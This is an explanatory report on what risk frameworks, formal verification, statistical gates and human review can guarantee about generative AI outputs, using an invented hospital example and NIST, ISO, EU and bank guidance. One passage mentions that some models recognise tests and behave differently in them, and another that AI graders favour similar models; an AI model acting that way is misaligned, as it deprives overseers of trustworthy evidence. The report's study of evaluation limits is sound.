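# Risk management, formal verification and human review of AI outputs: what each can guarantee

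## Three ways to decide whether an AI output may be used

A generative AI system produces open-ended content, such as text, computer code or plans, in response to a request. Hospitals, banks and software firms use such systems to draft documents that people will act on, so somebody has to decide whether a draft is fit to use. Organisations rely on three methods to decide: a risk-management framework (a documented procedure for handling risks), formal verification (mathematical proof that an object has a stated property) and human review (a person reads the output before it takes effect). These methods give different kinds of assurance about different objects, and people often credit one with assurance that only another could provide.

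### How a generative system writes

Most systems that generate text today run on a large language model, a program whose developers have adjusted billions of internal numbers until it predicts text well. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how such a model writes one token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) at a time. At each step, the model processes the request and the text it has written so far, then computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands. Software turns the scores into probabilities, and a component called the decoder picks one token, often at random in proportion to those probabilities. That token is added to the text and the step repeats. If "Tuesday" has a probability of 0.6 and "Wednesday" 0.3, random selection will produce "Tuesday" in about six out of ten runs of the same request and "Wednesday" in about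 three. The rest of the text can then differ too, because each later token depends on the earlier ones.

Hydari and Iqbal count roughly 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible sequences for a continuation of only 20 tokens, about a sentence, from a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. Nobody can inspect them all in advance, so reviewers have to check a sample, reason mathematically about the whole set, or wait and check the one output that appears.

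An operator can turn off random sampling by setting the "temperature" to zero, which makes the decoder always take the token with the highest score. Even then, the same request can give different text. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that in repeated runs at temperature zero, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, gave different outputs about a quarter of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, did so less than a tenth of the time. Both models are old, and the rates may not carry over to newer ones.

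The explanation is mostly arithmetic, as *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition matters. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Many people instead blame the chip's parallel cores, which finish in an unpredictable order, but when Thinking Machines' engineers repeated one large multiplication a thousand times, the result was identical every time. When two tokens have nearly equal scores, a difference in the last digit can change which one scores higher, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) also describes. The wording of a document can therefore depend on how busy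 the server was. Engineers can keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, but the model then runs somewhat more slowly.

Hydari and Iqbal worry most about agents, systems that act as well as write, for instance by searching a database or editing files. In an agent, one different token can lead to a different action. Given the same customer complaint, a support agent might ask a clarifying question in one run, look up the account in another, and recommend passing the case to a person in a third. Fixing the random seed makes the choice of tokens repeatable for the same input, but runs can still differ because the database may have changed between them.

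So approving one output gives little reason to trust the next, even on the same request. Repeatability would not make the outputs trustworthy either, since a system could produce the same wrong dose every time.

### Why a fluent output can be wrong

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were well-formed dates, but they were wrong, because his birthday is in autumn. Researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations.

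Kalai and colleagues explain a model's errors in writing by relating them to its errors in sorting valid statements from invalid ones. The model sorts a set of statements, half of them valid and half random errors, by counting as valid any statement to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that the model's error rate when it writes is at least about twice its error rate when it sorts, minus two corrections that are small in the cases of interest. Models seldom misspell because spelling follows patterns that help them sort correct spellings from incorrect ones, but birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthday facts in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has completed only its first stage of training should be expected to get at least a fifth of birthday facts wrong.

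Later training reduces the problem, and it could teach the model to answer "I don't know". But most of the standard tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so a model that guesses outscores one that abstains. Human ratings probably contribute too, because developers also train models on them, and raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them.

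*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reviews a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on every possible input. The proof doesn't give an error rate, and it would hold whether a model erred in one output in ten or one in a billion. The same review cites evidence from Kadavath and colleagues that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true/false questions, meaning that their confidence roughly matches how often they are right. That confidence is a useful signal, but it may not be as reliable for free-form text such as a medical letter.

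Putting the facts into the request does not remove the risk. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3 instead of 1. Newer models may well answer this question correctly, but this kind of error, where the output contradicts material in the request, is still the one to worry about when a system summarises a patient's record.

### What each of the three examines

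A risk-management framework applies to an organisation and its process. It sets out how staff identify, assess, treat and monitor risks, and who accepts the residual risk, which is the risk that remains once all the chosen safeguards are in place. The level of residual risk that an organisation or its regulator has decided to accept is its risk tolerance. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes one such framework for AI. An organisation that follows it works out how much risk management it needs given its risk tolerance, defines roles and responsibilities, and decides how often to review the process. The organisation can do all of this well and still send out an AI-written letter that is wrong, because none of these steps involves reading the letter.

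Formal verification proves that an artefact, such as a program or a circuit design, satisfies a specification, which is a precise statement that a machine can check. The proof holds in every case the specification covers, including cases that nobody thought to try. The specification stands in for a requirement, which is what people actually want, usually expressed in ordinary words. For example, "The dose must be right for this patient" is a requirement, while "The dose in the letter equals the dose in the latest prescription entry" is close to a specification. Proving that the specification is satisfied does not establish that the requirement is met, because if the prescription entry is wrong, a letter that copies it still passes. According to NIST's *Outline* (2025) for a planned standard on AI testing, formal verification of large models is not generally achievable, so a proof has to be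 about something smaller, such as the program that compares the two doses.

In human review, a person such as a doctor, lawyer or programmer reads a single output before it takes effect and can change or reject it. This is one form of human oversight, the wider activity of monitoring an AI system and intervening in it, which also includes tracking complaints over a month or switching the system off. A reviewer can notice faults that no specification mentions, such as an accurate letter that would needlessly frighten the patient. But reviewers get tired, and they are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite contrary evidence or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

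### Testing, verification, validation and assurance

Writers on AI use these words loosely, sometimes as synonyms. NIST distinguishes the first three, largely following existing international standards.

Testing is a procedure in which the tester decides in advance what to measure and how, so that someone else could repeat it. For example, a tester can score an AI system on how many questions from a fixed set it answers in the expected way. The score measures the system's performance on those questions, and estimating its performance on others requires statistical inference.

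Verification means checking that a product meets its specifications. Formal verification is the strictest way to do this, while testing is weaker but far more common. Validation means checking that the product serves its intended use. NIST takes its definition of validation from ISO 9000, an international standard on quality management, which requires objective evidence about "a specific intended use". Validation therefore depends on knowing the user, and a product can pass verification but fail validation. For example, a hospital might order software that keeps every summary under 300 words and receive exactly that, but its doctors might then find that 300 words are too few to describe a complicated stay.

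Assurance is broader. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of a system. Unlike the other terms, it includes communicating the result to people who took no part in the evaluation but have to rely on it. For example, an independent body provides assurance when it certifies a company's product so that customers and regulators can trust it to meet a standard.

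This vocabulary is not yet settled. At the end of July 2026, NIST still had only a draft outline of its testing standard. In August, with *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), it again asked for comments on how to define testing, evaluation, verification and validation.

### The UK portfolio of assurance techniques

The *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* is a public collection of case studies that the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) first published in June 2023. Its introduction describes eight techniques, including formal verification and conformity assessment, which is a check before a product reaches the market that it meets the expectations set for it. The portfolio's search tool, which the UK government updated in April 2026, lists eleven techniques, including those two and risk assessment.

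The UK government's 2024 guide treats these techniques as complements. It tells organisations to use several in combination, with a smaller range for low-risk uses and a more robust combination for high-risk ones.

Formal verification can show that a model meets its written requirements, but it does not cover risks that nobody wrote down. The guide overstates this in one of its examples, where a bank has consultants formally verify an updated AI model that supports mortgage decisions, so that "any potential risks or errors are identified" before use. Finding unwritten risks is the purpose of a risk assessment, which the guide illustrates separately with an online education company whose staff hold workshops to list what could go wrong.

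None of these lists includes human review, perhaps because the guidance covers systems and organisations, while a reviewer checks a single document.

### An invented hospital

In this invented example, doctors at a hospital use an AI assistant to draft discharge summaries, the letters that go to patients and their family doctors. The assistant drafts 10,000 summaries a month. Each contains a drug dose and a narrative, a few paragraphs on why the patient came in, what the staff did and what should happen next. The dose is wrong in 200 drafts and the narrative contains a wrong statement in 300, with no draft having both errors. A doctor signs every summary before it leaves the ward.

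A draft might give a dose of 50 mg where the record has 5 mg. It might say the patient has no allergies when the notes describe a reaction to penicillin, or list a follow-up appointment that nobody booked. Drafts with these errors read as smoothly as correct ones, and nobody at the hospital knows which drafts are wrong when they arrive.

The hospital's managers can decide which errors matter most, how many to tolerate and who answers for them. A programmer can write a small program that compares the dose in each draft with the dose in the record, and can try to prove that the program does so correctly. The narrative is much harder to check this way, since nobody has a precise rule for whether a few paragraphs are a fair account of a patient's stay. For that, the hospital depends mainly on the doctor who reads and signs the draft.

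## What counts as a guarantee

A guarantee is a claim together with the conditions under which it holds. For example, a hospital might claim that no letter leaves with a dose that differs from the record. To make this a guarantee, someone must add the conditions: every letter passes through a program that compares its dose with the record, the program has no bug that lets a mismatch through, and it reads the right patient's record. If any of these conditions fails, the claim may still be true by luck, but the hospital has no grounds for relying on it.

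*Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) sorts guarantees by the kind of claim. The paper, an October 2026 preprint, consists largely of definitions, so it should be judged by whether they separate things people usually confuse. Tan splits a job into small units of work and gives each its own arrangement. Where an AI system may produce the result, a gate either releases its output or sends the work to a fallback, such as another attempt by the system or a person doing it by hand.

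### Four kinds of claim

A logical guarantee covers each accepted output individually. Write x for the request and its attached material, y for the AI's output and S for the specification. The guarantee is

accepted(x, y) ⇒ S(x, y)

for every valid input x and every output y. In words, whatever the gate accepts satisfies the specification. The main condition is verifier soundness: the checking program must never accept something that violates the specification. The quality of the AI model doesn't come into it. A model that got nine doses in ten wrong would cause a great many rejections, but the accepted letters would still have doses that match the record.

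A statistical guarantee applies to a population of outputs, for example "at most 1% of the discharge summaries that the gate accepts contain a wrong statement". A doctor cannot use it to determine for certain whether a particular summary contains one.

A procedural guarantee is a claim that an authorised person accepted the output before its release. Tan requires a record of who the person was, what they accepted and why, and which parts came from the AI. In a variant, the AI only advises and the person writes the final text. As Tan puts it, "human authority does not imply human correctness", so the claim can be true of a letter that contains a tenfold overdose.

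The fourth kind, conformity, is an addition to Tan's scheme. It is the claim that an organisation's process followed a stated framework over a stated period, provided that the audit covered the relevant departments and the process has not changed since. Tan mentions NIST's risk-management framework but does not claim that it corresponds to the scheme. Conformity belongs on the list because organisations offer it as a reason to trust their AI systems, and because it concerns the organisation, whereas the other three kinds concern outputs or their release.

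Tan also describes two arrangements that keep AI-produced work out of the result, and sets a fixed order for choosing among all the arrangements. If an established tool already does the job and AI would add nothing, people keep using the tool. If AI cannot usefully contribute, or the organisation forbids it, people do the work alone. If AI may advise but its text may not become the final product, a person writes the product. For all other work, Tan looks for a sound verifier, then for a statistical gate, and otherwise leaves acceptance to a person. Only a verifier that already exists counts.

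In the invented hospital, a program that can look up the right dose to check a letter could also insert the dose itself, so the AI would have no reason to write that line. The check is more useful where the AI mentions doses within ordinary sentences.

### What supports the conditions

Every condition needs evidence, and Tan distinguishes four kinds. Proof is a mathematical argument, ideally checked by a machine. Data can support a condition such as "this month's patients resemble last month's", but always with some statistical uncertainty. An organisational decision settles matters of authority, such as which doctors may sign letters. Engineering judgement covers assumptions that are supported by testing, review and past experience but not proved.

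In Tan's terms, only proof fully discharges a condition. The other kinds leave it "satisfied with stated evidence". For example, running a dose checker on a thousand sample letters gives good reason to think the checker is sound, but a bug could still affect the next letter.

A single guarantee usually needs several kinds of evidence. A statistical guarantee depends on a theorem, data about the population, a decision to keep the same model version and engineering judgement about which cases belong to the population. Logical guarantees also rest on mixed evidence. In Tan's case study of an aircraft wing spar, the evidence that the checker was sound came from tests and code review, so "whatever passes satisfies the specification" was an engineering claim, even though it had the form of a logical one.

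Tan lets an organisation assert a guarantee only when it has adequate evidence for every condition. Tan concedes that deciding what is adequate is a judgement.

### Statistical acceptance

Statistical acceptance means releasing outputs that pass a gate whose error rate has been bounded, at a stated confidence, using a sample from the same population. It suits properties that experts can judge on a sample but can't practically judge on every output. The gate uses something easy to compute, such as a score from automatic checks, and accepts outputs that score above a threshold.

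The error of such a gate, η, is the probability that an accepted output violates the specification, and its coverage is the probability that it accepts an output. Raising the threshold can reduce the error but lowers coverage. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) calls this trade-off fundamental.

η counts only accepted outputs. This matters because the error rate across all drafts can be low even when many accepted drafts are wrong. Suppose a gate accepts 100 of the hospital's 10,000 monthly drafts and 50 of those 100 are wrong (these figures are also invented). Only 0.5% of all drafts are both wrong and accepted, but half the letters that patients receive through the gate are wrong.

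Tan states the full guarantee as

P(η ≤ α and coverage ≥ c) ≥ 1 − δ

where α is the highest tolerable error, c is the lowest tolerable coverage and δ is the tolerable chance that an unlucky sample misleads everyone. The minimum coverage rules out a gate that is never wrong because it never accepts anything. Earlier methods typically bound the error and then maximise or report the coverage; requiring both at once is Tan's own construction.

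The sample sizes are easiest to derive when the sample contains no failures. Suppose the hospital fixes its gate in advance, takes k letters that the gate accepted, and asks senior doctors to check each against the full notes. They find nothing wrong. If the true error rate were η and the letters were independent, the chance of k clean letters in a row would be (1 − η)ᵏ. The hospital can rule out any η that makes this chance smaller than δ. To rule out every rate above α, it needs

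k ≥ ln(δ) / ln(1 − α) ≈ ln(1/δ) / α

At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is almost exactly 3, so a rule of thumb for the number of accepted letters needed without a failure is 3 divided by the target error rate. The exact formula gives 299 letters for an error rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%. If a senior doctor spends twenty minutes on each letter, the first target takes about 100 hours and the second about 1,000. At 60% coverage, the assistant would have to draft about 500 letters to supply the 299.

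The 95% confidence level means that a gate with a true error rate of 1% or more would produce 299 clean letters less than one time in twenty. It does not mean that each letter is 95% likely to be right.

Even good gates often fail this test. If the true error rate is 0.5%, half the target, the chance of 299 clean letters is only about 22%. Testers can allow a few failures, but then they need more trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a paper on certifying AI control programs, gives the numbers for a looser target. Showing an error rate below 5% at 90% confidence takes 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, or 105 with two.

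The testers have to choose a row of that list before they start. If they see one failure in 45 trials and then continue to 77, a bad system has had two chances to pass, and the real confidence is below 90%. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method that avoids this problem for a related quantity, the probability of meeting a failure that testing has not yet found. The method computes an upper limit that, with high probability, stays above the true value throughout testing, so testers can check the limit after every trial and stop once it is low enough.

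Testing cannot practically rule out very rare failures. By the same formula, ruling out an error rate of one in a million takes about three million clean trials. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this reasoning to AI safety tests, where testers send a model requests it should refuse. AdvBench, one such test, has 520 prompts, which is more than enough to detect harm that occurs once in 100 requests. But a clean result on all 520 is 0.77 times as likely from a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 requests as from one that misbehaves once in 2,000, so it does little to distinguish them.

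### A medical gate in practice

*Unanimously Wrong* (Wang, Wang and Yang, 2026) presents a statistical gate for a system that answers multiple-choice medical questions. The system asks the same small model each question eight times. All eight answers agreed in the first round on 746 questions from the MedQA test, and 100 of those unanimous answers were wrong.

Counting votes could not separate the 100 from the rest, so Wang and colleagues scored each answer on two other signals. The first was whether the reasons given for the eight answers supported one another. The second was whether the answer changed when the system retrieved evidence against it and asked the question again. Across three sets of questions, wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and right answers 3.3% to 5.5%.

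Wang and colleagues then had to choose a threshold. Trying twenty thresholds on the same data and keeping the best-looking one probably means picking a lucky one, so they made the statistical test stricter in proportion to the number of candidate thresholds. With a target error of 15%, the gate accepted 55% of the unanimous answers, and 9.0% of the accepted answers were wrong.

Only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so a gate that accepted them all would have met the 15% target. The method withheld nearly half of them because the calibration sample was too small to show this with enough confidence. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the sample with more questions of the same kind, coverage rose to 89%. The larger sample also made a 10% target achievable, but with only 22% coverage. In statistical acceptance, a shortage of labelled examples reduces coverage even when the model is good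 enough to meet the target.

A poor score also makes the gate accept fewer answers but does not invalidate the bound. Newer models would presumably make fewer errors than the small ones in this experiment. Nobody has yet shown that the two signals work on free text such as a discharge summary.

### Why the bound lapses

A clean sample is evidence about one model version working on one population. If the supplier replaces the model, the hospital's 299 clean letters are evidence only about the old one. The new model may be better on average and still make mistakes that the old one never made. Changing the standing instructions sent with each request can have the same effect. Ordinary variation from run to run is harmless by comparison, because the sample already includes it.

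A change in the patient population can break the bound even when the software stays the same. Suppose accepted letters are wrong in 0.2% of adult cases and 5% of children's cases, and one letter in twenty concerns a child. The overall error rate is 0.44%. If a nearby children's hospital then closes and the share of letters about children rises to two in five, the error rate rises to 2.1%, and a bound of 1% no longer holds.

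Wang and colleagues encountered a version of this problem when they pooled MedQA with a second set of medical questions. Unanimous answers were wrong 13.4% of the time on one set and 17.7% on the other, and the method could not certify any threshold for the pooled set. They advise hospitals to calibrate on their own mix of cases and recalibrate when that mix changes. Tan also requires monitoring for such shifts and recalibration after any material change in the model or the population.

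The test may also fail to represent the population from the start. Kaur points out that some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, in which case a clean result is weak evidence about ordinary use, however many trials it includes. Repetition is another problem, because 299 letters about the same dozen patients are not 299 independent trials.

### Several models that agree

An easier method is to ask several models and accept the answer when they agree. The benefit depends entirely on the models making errors independently. If they do, three models that each err one time in ten will all be wrong together only once in a thousand times.

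In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how far real models depart from it. They took two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and one from 349, and looked at the questions that both models in a pair got wrong. In the smaller collection, the two models gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. In the larger one, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even after accounting for company, design and size.

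Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models, using a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also asked models to grade other models' answers, and the graders favoured models that resembled them. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the same questions (51% against 41%).

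Both teams measured similarity mostly on multiple-choice questions, and exam writers include tempting wrong answers on purpose, so some of the overlap may come from the questions. The cause makes little difference to someone deciding whether to accept an answer. The models on these lists are old, but the pattern has persisted. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions.

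Agreement among models is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that it can be a better signal than models trained to check reasoning. On 198 science questions, though, the whole panel agreed on a wrong answer six times. The paper discounts two of these cases and traces the other four to shared conventions or assumptions. Variety among the models helps. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the mixture of graders that shared the fewest errors combined leading commercial models with openly available ones. *Learning to Trust the Crowd* (2026) describes agreement as neither necessary nor sufficient for a correct answer, which seems about right.

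Agreement between models can be part of the score a statistical gate uses, but it can't replace calibration. According to Tan, correlated errors do not by themselves invalidate a properly calibrated gate, though they may reduce the coverage it can reach. If the models often agree on wrong answers, those answers appear in the calibration sample and the threshold has to rise.

### A decision that happens once

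Suppose the hospital asks its AI assistant for a plan to move the intensive care unit to a new building. The move will happen only once, so there is no population of similar plans to sample and no error rate to bound. Tan declines to use someone's subjective probability instead. Treating the plan as one of "all AI-written hospital plans" would not help, because the hospital has no reference answers for those plans and no reason to think they resemble this one.

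The other kinds of guarantee are still possible. A program can verify that no step of the plan leaves a patient without a ventilator, if someone writes that requirement as a specification. A named person can take responsibility for accepting the plan, and an auditor can confirm that the hospital followed its own procedure for major changes. For the parts of the plan that no specification covers, the hospital has the named person's approval but no error rate.

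### A sound check that rejects nearly everything

A verifier that rejects every output is sound, because it never accepts one that violates the specification. The logical guarantee is trivially true, since there are no accepted outputs for it to apply to. A less extreme dose checker might require the letter to match the record character for character, and so reject "5mg" where the record has "5 mg".

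Tan argues that rejecting correct outputs reduces efficiency but not assurance. That is true for the outputs the verifier accepts. But suppose the strict checker accepts 300 of the 10,000 drafts and sends the other 9,700 to doctors, who then have little time to read each one. Most letters leave the hospital after only a hurried reading, and the proof covers just 3% of all the letters. Tan does ask organisations to report how often the verifier accepts outputs and to find separate evidence for the quality of the fallback. Anyone who cites the proof should give the acceptance rate with it.

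### Whether the kinds form one scale

Tan claims that these guarantees cannot be placed on a single scale. The invented hospital can test this claim, because it could choose between a narrow proof and a broad statistical bound. If the prescription record is right, a sound and complete dose checker would stop exactly the 200 drafts with a wrong dose. It would release the month's other 9,800, including the 300 with a wrong narrative, an error rate of about 3%. A statistical gate that also released 9,800 letters, with an error rate of at most 1% for doses and narratives together, would let through at most about 98 wrong letters, but any of them might have the wrong dose.

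Neither option is better in every respect. If all 98 of those errors were wrong doses, the hospital should prefer the dose checker if it considers a wrong dose a little more than three times as bad as a wrong narrative, or worse. If they were all narrative errors, it should prefer the statistical gate. The hospital's managers have to decide how bad each error is as part of their risk tolerance, because neither the proof nor the bound determines that.

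This supports Tan, with a qualification. An organisation can put its options on one scale by estimating the expected harm of each, and in practice it must do something like this to choose. But the type of guarantee doesn't determine the ranking, so people are wrong to assume that anything proven must be safer than anything sampled.

A sound verifier and a statistical gate can be compared without such weighting if they use the same specification. The error rate among the outputs the verifier accepts is then zero, provided it accepts any, so it meets every error target that the gate could meet. Its coverage may still be lower. This comparison does not hold when the specifications differ, as they do between the hospital's dose checker and its gate for whole letters.

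Tan's order of choice is the verifier, then the statistical gate, then the person. Ranking the verifier above the statistical gate follows from the comparison just made. The person comes last because a person can accept an output without a specification or a calibration sample, and so remains available when both are missing. The scheme does not show that a statistical gate makes fewer mistakes than a doctor.

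A doctor's signature has no known error rate, so nobody can compare it with a bound of 1%. The hospital could measure one by planting known errors in a sample of drafts and counting how many the doctors miss. The result would be a statistical claim about those doctors reading those letters, subject to the usual conditions, and the hospital would have to measure again when the staff or the workload changed.

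## What risk-management frameworks require, and what conformity shows

The hospital has to decide whether to use its AI assistant even though nobody knows how many errors its doctors miss. A risk-management framework gives the managers a procedure for making that decision and recording who made it. The procedure usually has seven steps, though their names vary between frameworks: set the context, identify the risks, analyse them, evaluate the result against a tolerance, treat whatever is too high, accept what remains, and monitor. An organisation can follow these steps and claim conformity without knowing how many patients its letters harm.

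### The cycle, step by step

Setting the context means writing down what the system is for, who will use it and what could affect it. The hospital's managers record what the assistant drafts, who signs it, and that the supplier can change the underlying model. They also set a tolerance, the amount of risk they will accept. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central part of the institute's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), places this decision in the "map" stage, which most users work through before they measure anything. That order is sensible, because managers who have already seen the estimated risk will be tempted to set a tolerance just above it. NIST leaves the number to the organisation, and the invented hospital's managers choose 0.5 serious harms a month, or six a year.

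To identify risks, staff list what could go wrong, and the later steps can deal only with risks on that list. The hospital's list would start with wrong doses and wrong narratives. It might also include letters that frighten patients, and young doctors who never learn to write summaries. NIST suggests drawing on past uses of similar systems, public reports of incidents and feedback from people outside the team.

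Analysis gives each risk a likelihood and a severity. Of the month's 10,000 drafts, 500 are faulty. Assume that the doctors catch and correct 60% of these, so that 200 faulty letters go out, and that each has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm. The expected harm is then

500 × 0.4 × 0.005 = 1 serious harm a month

To evaluate the risk, the managers compare this figure with the tolerance. The figure is twice the tolerance, so on these invented numbers the hospital should not use the assistant in its current form.

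But the 0.5% is a guess. Many wrong letters do no harm, because a pharmacist queries the dose or the family doctor already knows about an omitted allergy. Nobody at the hospital has counted how often that happens. Suppose the staff consider anything from 0.1% to 1% plausible. The table gives the consequences, again with invented figures.

| Chance that a faulty letter causes serious harm | Serious harms a month if doctors catch 60% | Share doctors must catch to meet the tolerance |
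|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 0% |
| 0.25% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.5% | 1 | 80% |
| 1% | 2 | 90% |

The decision depends on the true chance, which nobody has measured. The hospital meets its tolerance if that chance is 0.25% or less, and the staff's range extends both below and above that figure. At 0.1%, the hospital would just meet the tolerance even if the doctors stopped reviewing altogether. At 1%, the doctors would have to catch nine in ten faulty drafts to meet it.

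Measuring the chance that a faulty letter causes serious harm would be slow. Staff would have to follow up about 1,200 faulty letters and find no serious harm before they could say, with 95% confidence, that the chance is below 0.25%. This follows from the rule of thumb for samples without failures, which divides 3 by the target rate. The hospital sends out that many faulty letters in six months, among 60,000 letters in total. Checking all 60,000 at twenty minutes each would take about 20,000 hours, or ten doctors working full time for a year. Starting from patients who came to serious harm and checking whether a letter contributed would take less work, but it would miss every case where nobody thinks of the letter.

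NIST lists four ways to treat a risk: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept it. Adding a dose checker would mitigate the risk. Suppose it stops all 200 drafts with a wrong dose. The doctors still miss 120 of the 300 wrong narratives. If each of these has a 0.5% chance of causing serious harm, they cause an average of 0.6 serious harms a month, which is still too many. But a wrong dose is probably more dangerous than a wrong narrative. If the chance of serious harm were 1% for a wrong dose and about 0.17% for a wrong narrative, the average over all 500 faulty drafts would still be 0.5%, but the checker would cut the expected number of serious harms from 1 to 0.2 a month. The managers can't tell whether the checker is enough until they analyse the two kinds of error separately.

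Insurance would transfer the financial cost of an error but wouldn't reduce the harm to patients. The hospital could avoid the AI risk by having doctors write every letter, and NIST asks organisations to consider alternatives without AI. But doctors also make mistakes, and a tolerance that applies only to the AI system doesn't take those into account. If letters written by doctors cause 1.5 serious harms a month and the assistant causes 1, rejecting the assistant makes patients less safe.

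Someone then has to accept the residual risk. NIST makes an organisation's executives responsible for decisions about AI risk and asks for a written record of the residual risk to the system's users. At the hospital, the medical director might sign a statement that the assistant may cause one serious harm a month. An honest statement would also give the range, from 0.2 to 2 serious harms a month.

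Monitoring tests whether the estimate was right and whether it still holds. Serious harms are rare, so counting them takes a long time to reveal a mistake. If the true rate is one a month and the harms are independent, 37% of months and 5% of quarters will pass without any. Staff learn faster from frequent events, such as doctors' corrections to drafts. But the share of drafts corrected is hard to interpret, because it can fall either when the drafts improve or when the doctors read less carefully.

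### NIST, ISO and the EU's Article 9

NIST wrote the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) for organisations of any size in any sector, and its use is voluntary. Its Core divides the work into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage) and lists 72 outcomes under them. NIST stresses that these outcomes are not a checklist and that an organisation may select only some of them. Two hospitals that follow the AI RMF may therefore have done quite different things.

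One of the 72 outcomes would answer the invented hospital's question: the system "is demonstrated to be safe", with a residual risk no greater than the tolerance. The hospital cannot demonstrate this because it doesn't know how often a faulty letter harms a patient. Another outcome is that staff properly document any risk they will not or cannot measure, which the hospital can achieve by recording that it doesn't know the rate of harm. Since users may select outcomes, managers could truthfully report the second and leave out the first.

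In July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile, a companion document on risks that generative systems create or make worse. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) summarises it. The risks include confabulation (NIST's word for hallucination), harmful content and loss of privacy. The Profile's measures include testing before deployment, tracking where content came from and disclosing incidents. A hospital that uses the Profile is less likely to leave false statements off its list of risks, but it still has to find out how often they occur.

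In August 2026, NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) still carried a notice that a revision is in progress. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change from the framework. The April 2026 release listed on NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page is a concept note for a profile on critical infrastructure, not a draft of version 2.0.

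The international standard ISO/IEC 23894 sets out techniques for identifying, analysing, evaluating and treating AI risks. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42001, describes an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, objectives and routines for improvement that an organisation uses to run its AI work. Auditors can certify an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001, so a hospital could ask its supplier for a certificate. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that the auditors check whether management processes exist, not whether staff understand what they are building. Anthropic and OpenAI both hold certificates that cover the development of their models.

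Once the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, Article 9 requires the provider of such a system to document and run a risk-management system throughout the AI system's life. As Irigoyen and colleagues describe it, the provider identifies the risks, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then reduces them through the AI system's design, further controls, and information and training for users, and it tests the AI system's performance. Before the AI system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment that also covers data quality, transparency, robustness and human oversight, which has its own article in the Act.

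Article 9 binds the provider, usually the company that built the system, so a hospital that buys the assistant can't fulfil the duty for it. High-risk uses include medical diagnosis, hiring and credit. The provider would first have to settle the legal question of whether drafting a letter after treatment also counts as high-risk. Even if it does, the provider manages risk for the system as sold to many hospitals and will not know how carefully the doctors on one ward read their drafts. In the invented example, the residual risk depends heavily on how carefully they read.

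### US banks and the generative exclusion

Banks have used mathematical models for decades, for example to estimate whether a borrower will repay, and US regulators have long published guidance on managing the risk that a model is wrong or that staff misuse it. On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, replaced their 2011 guidance with a shorter text. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as SR 26-2, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, and the OCC issued it with Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

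For models in its scope, the guidance describes a more thorough examination than the AI RMF does. Experts check whether the model's design is sound, compare its outputs with what later happens, and monitor it while it is in use. The regulators also recommend "effective challenge", in which objective experts criticise the model and have enough standing in the bank to get it changed. They concede that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation, and that an accurate model is still risky if staff use it for the wrong purpose.

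In a footnote, the regulators exclude generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling these systems "novel and rapidly evolving." They say a bank's own risk-management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell takes this to mean that generative systems remain subject to supervision and to the general expectations that apply to any bank. That reading seems right, but the footnote gives no method for validating a system that writes text.

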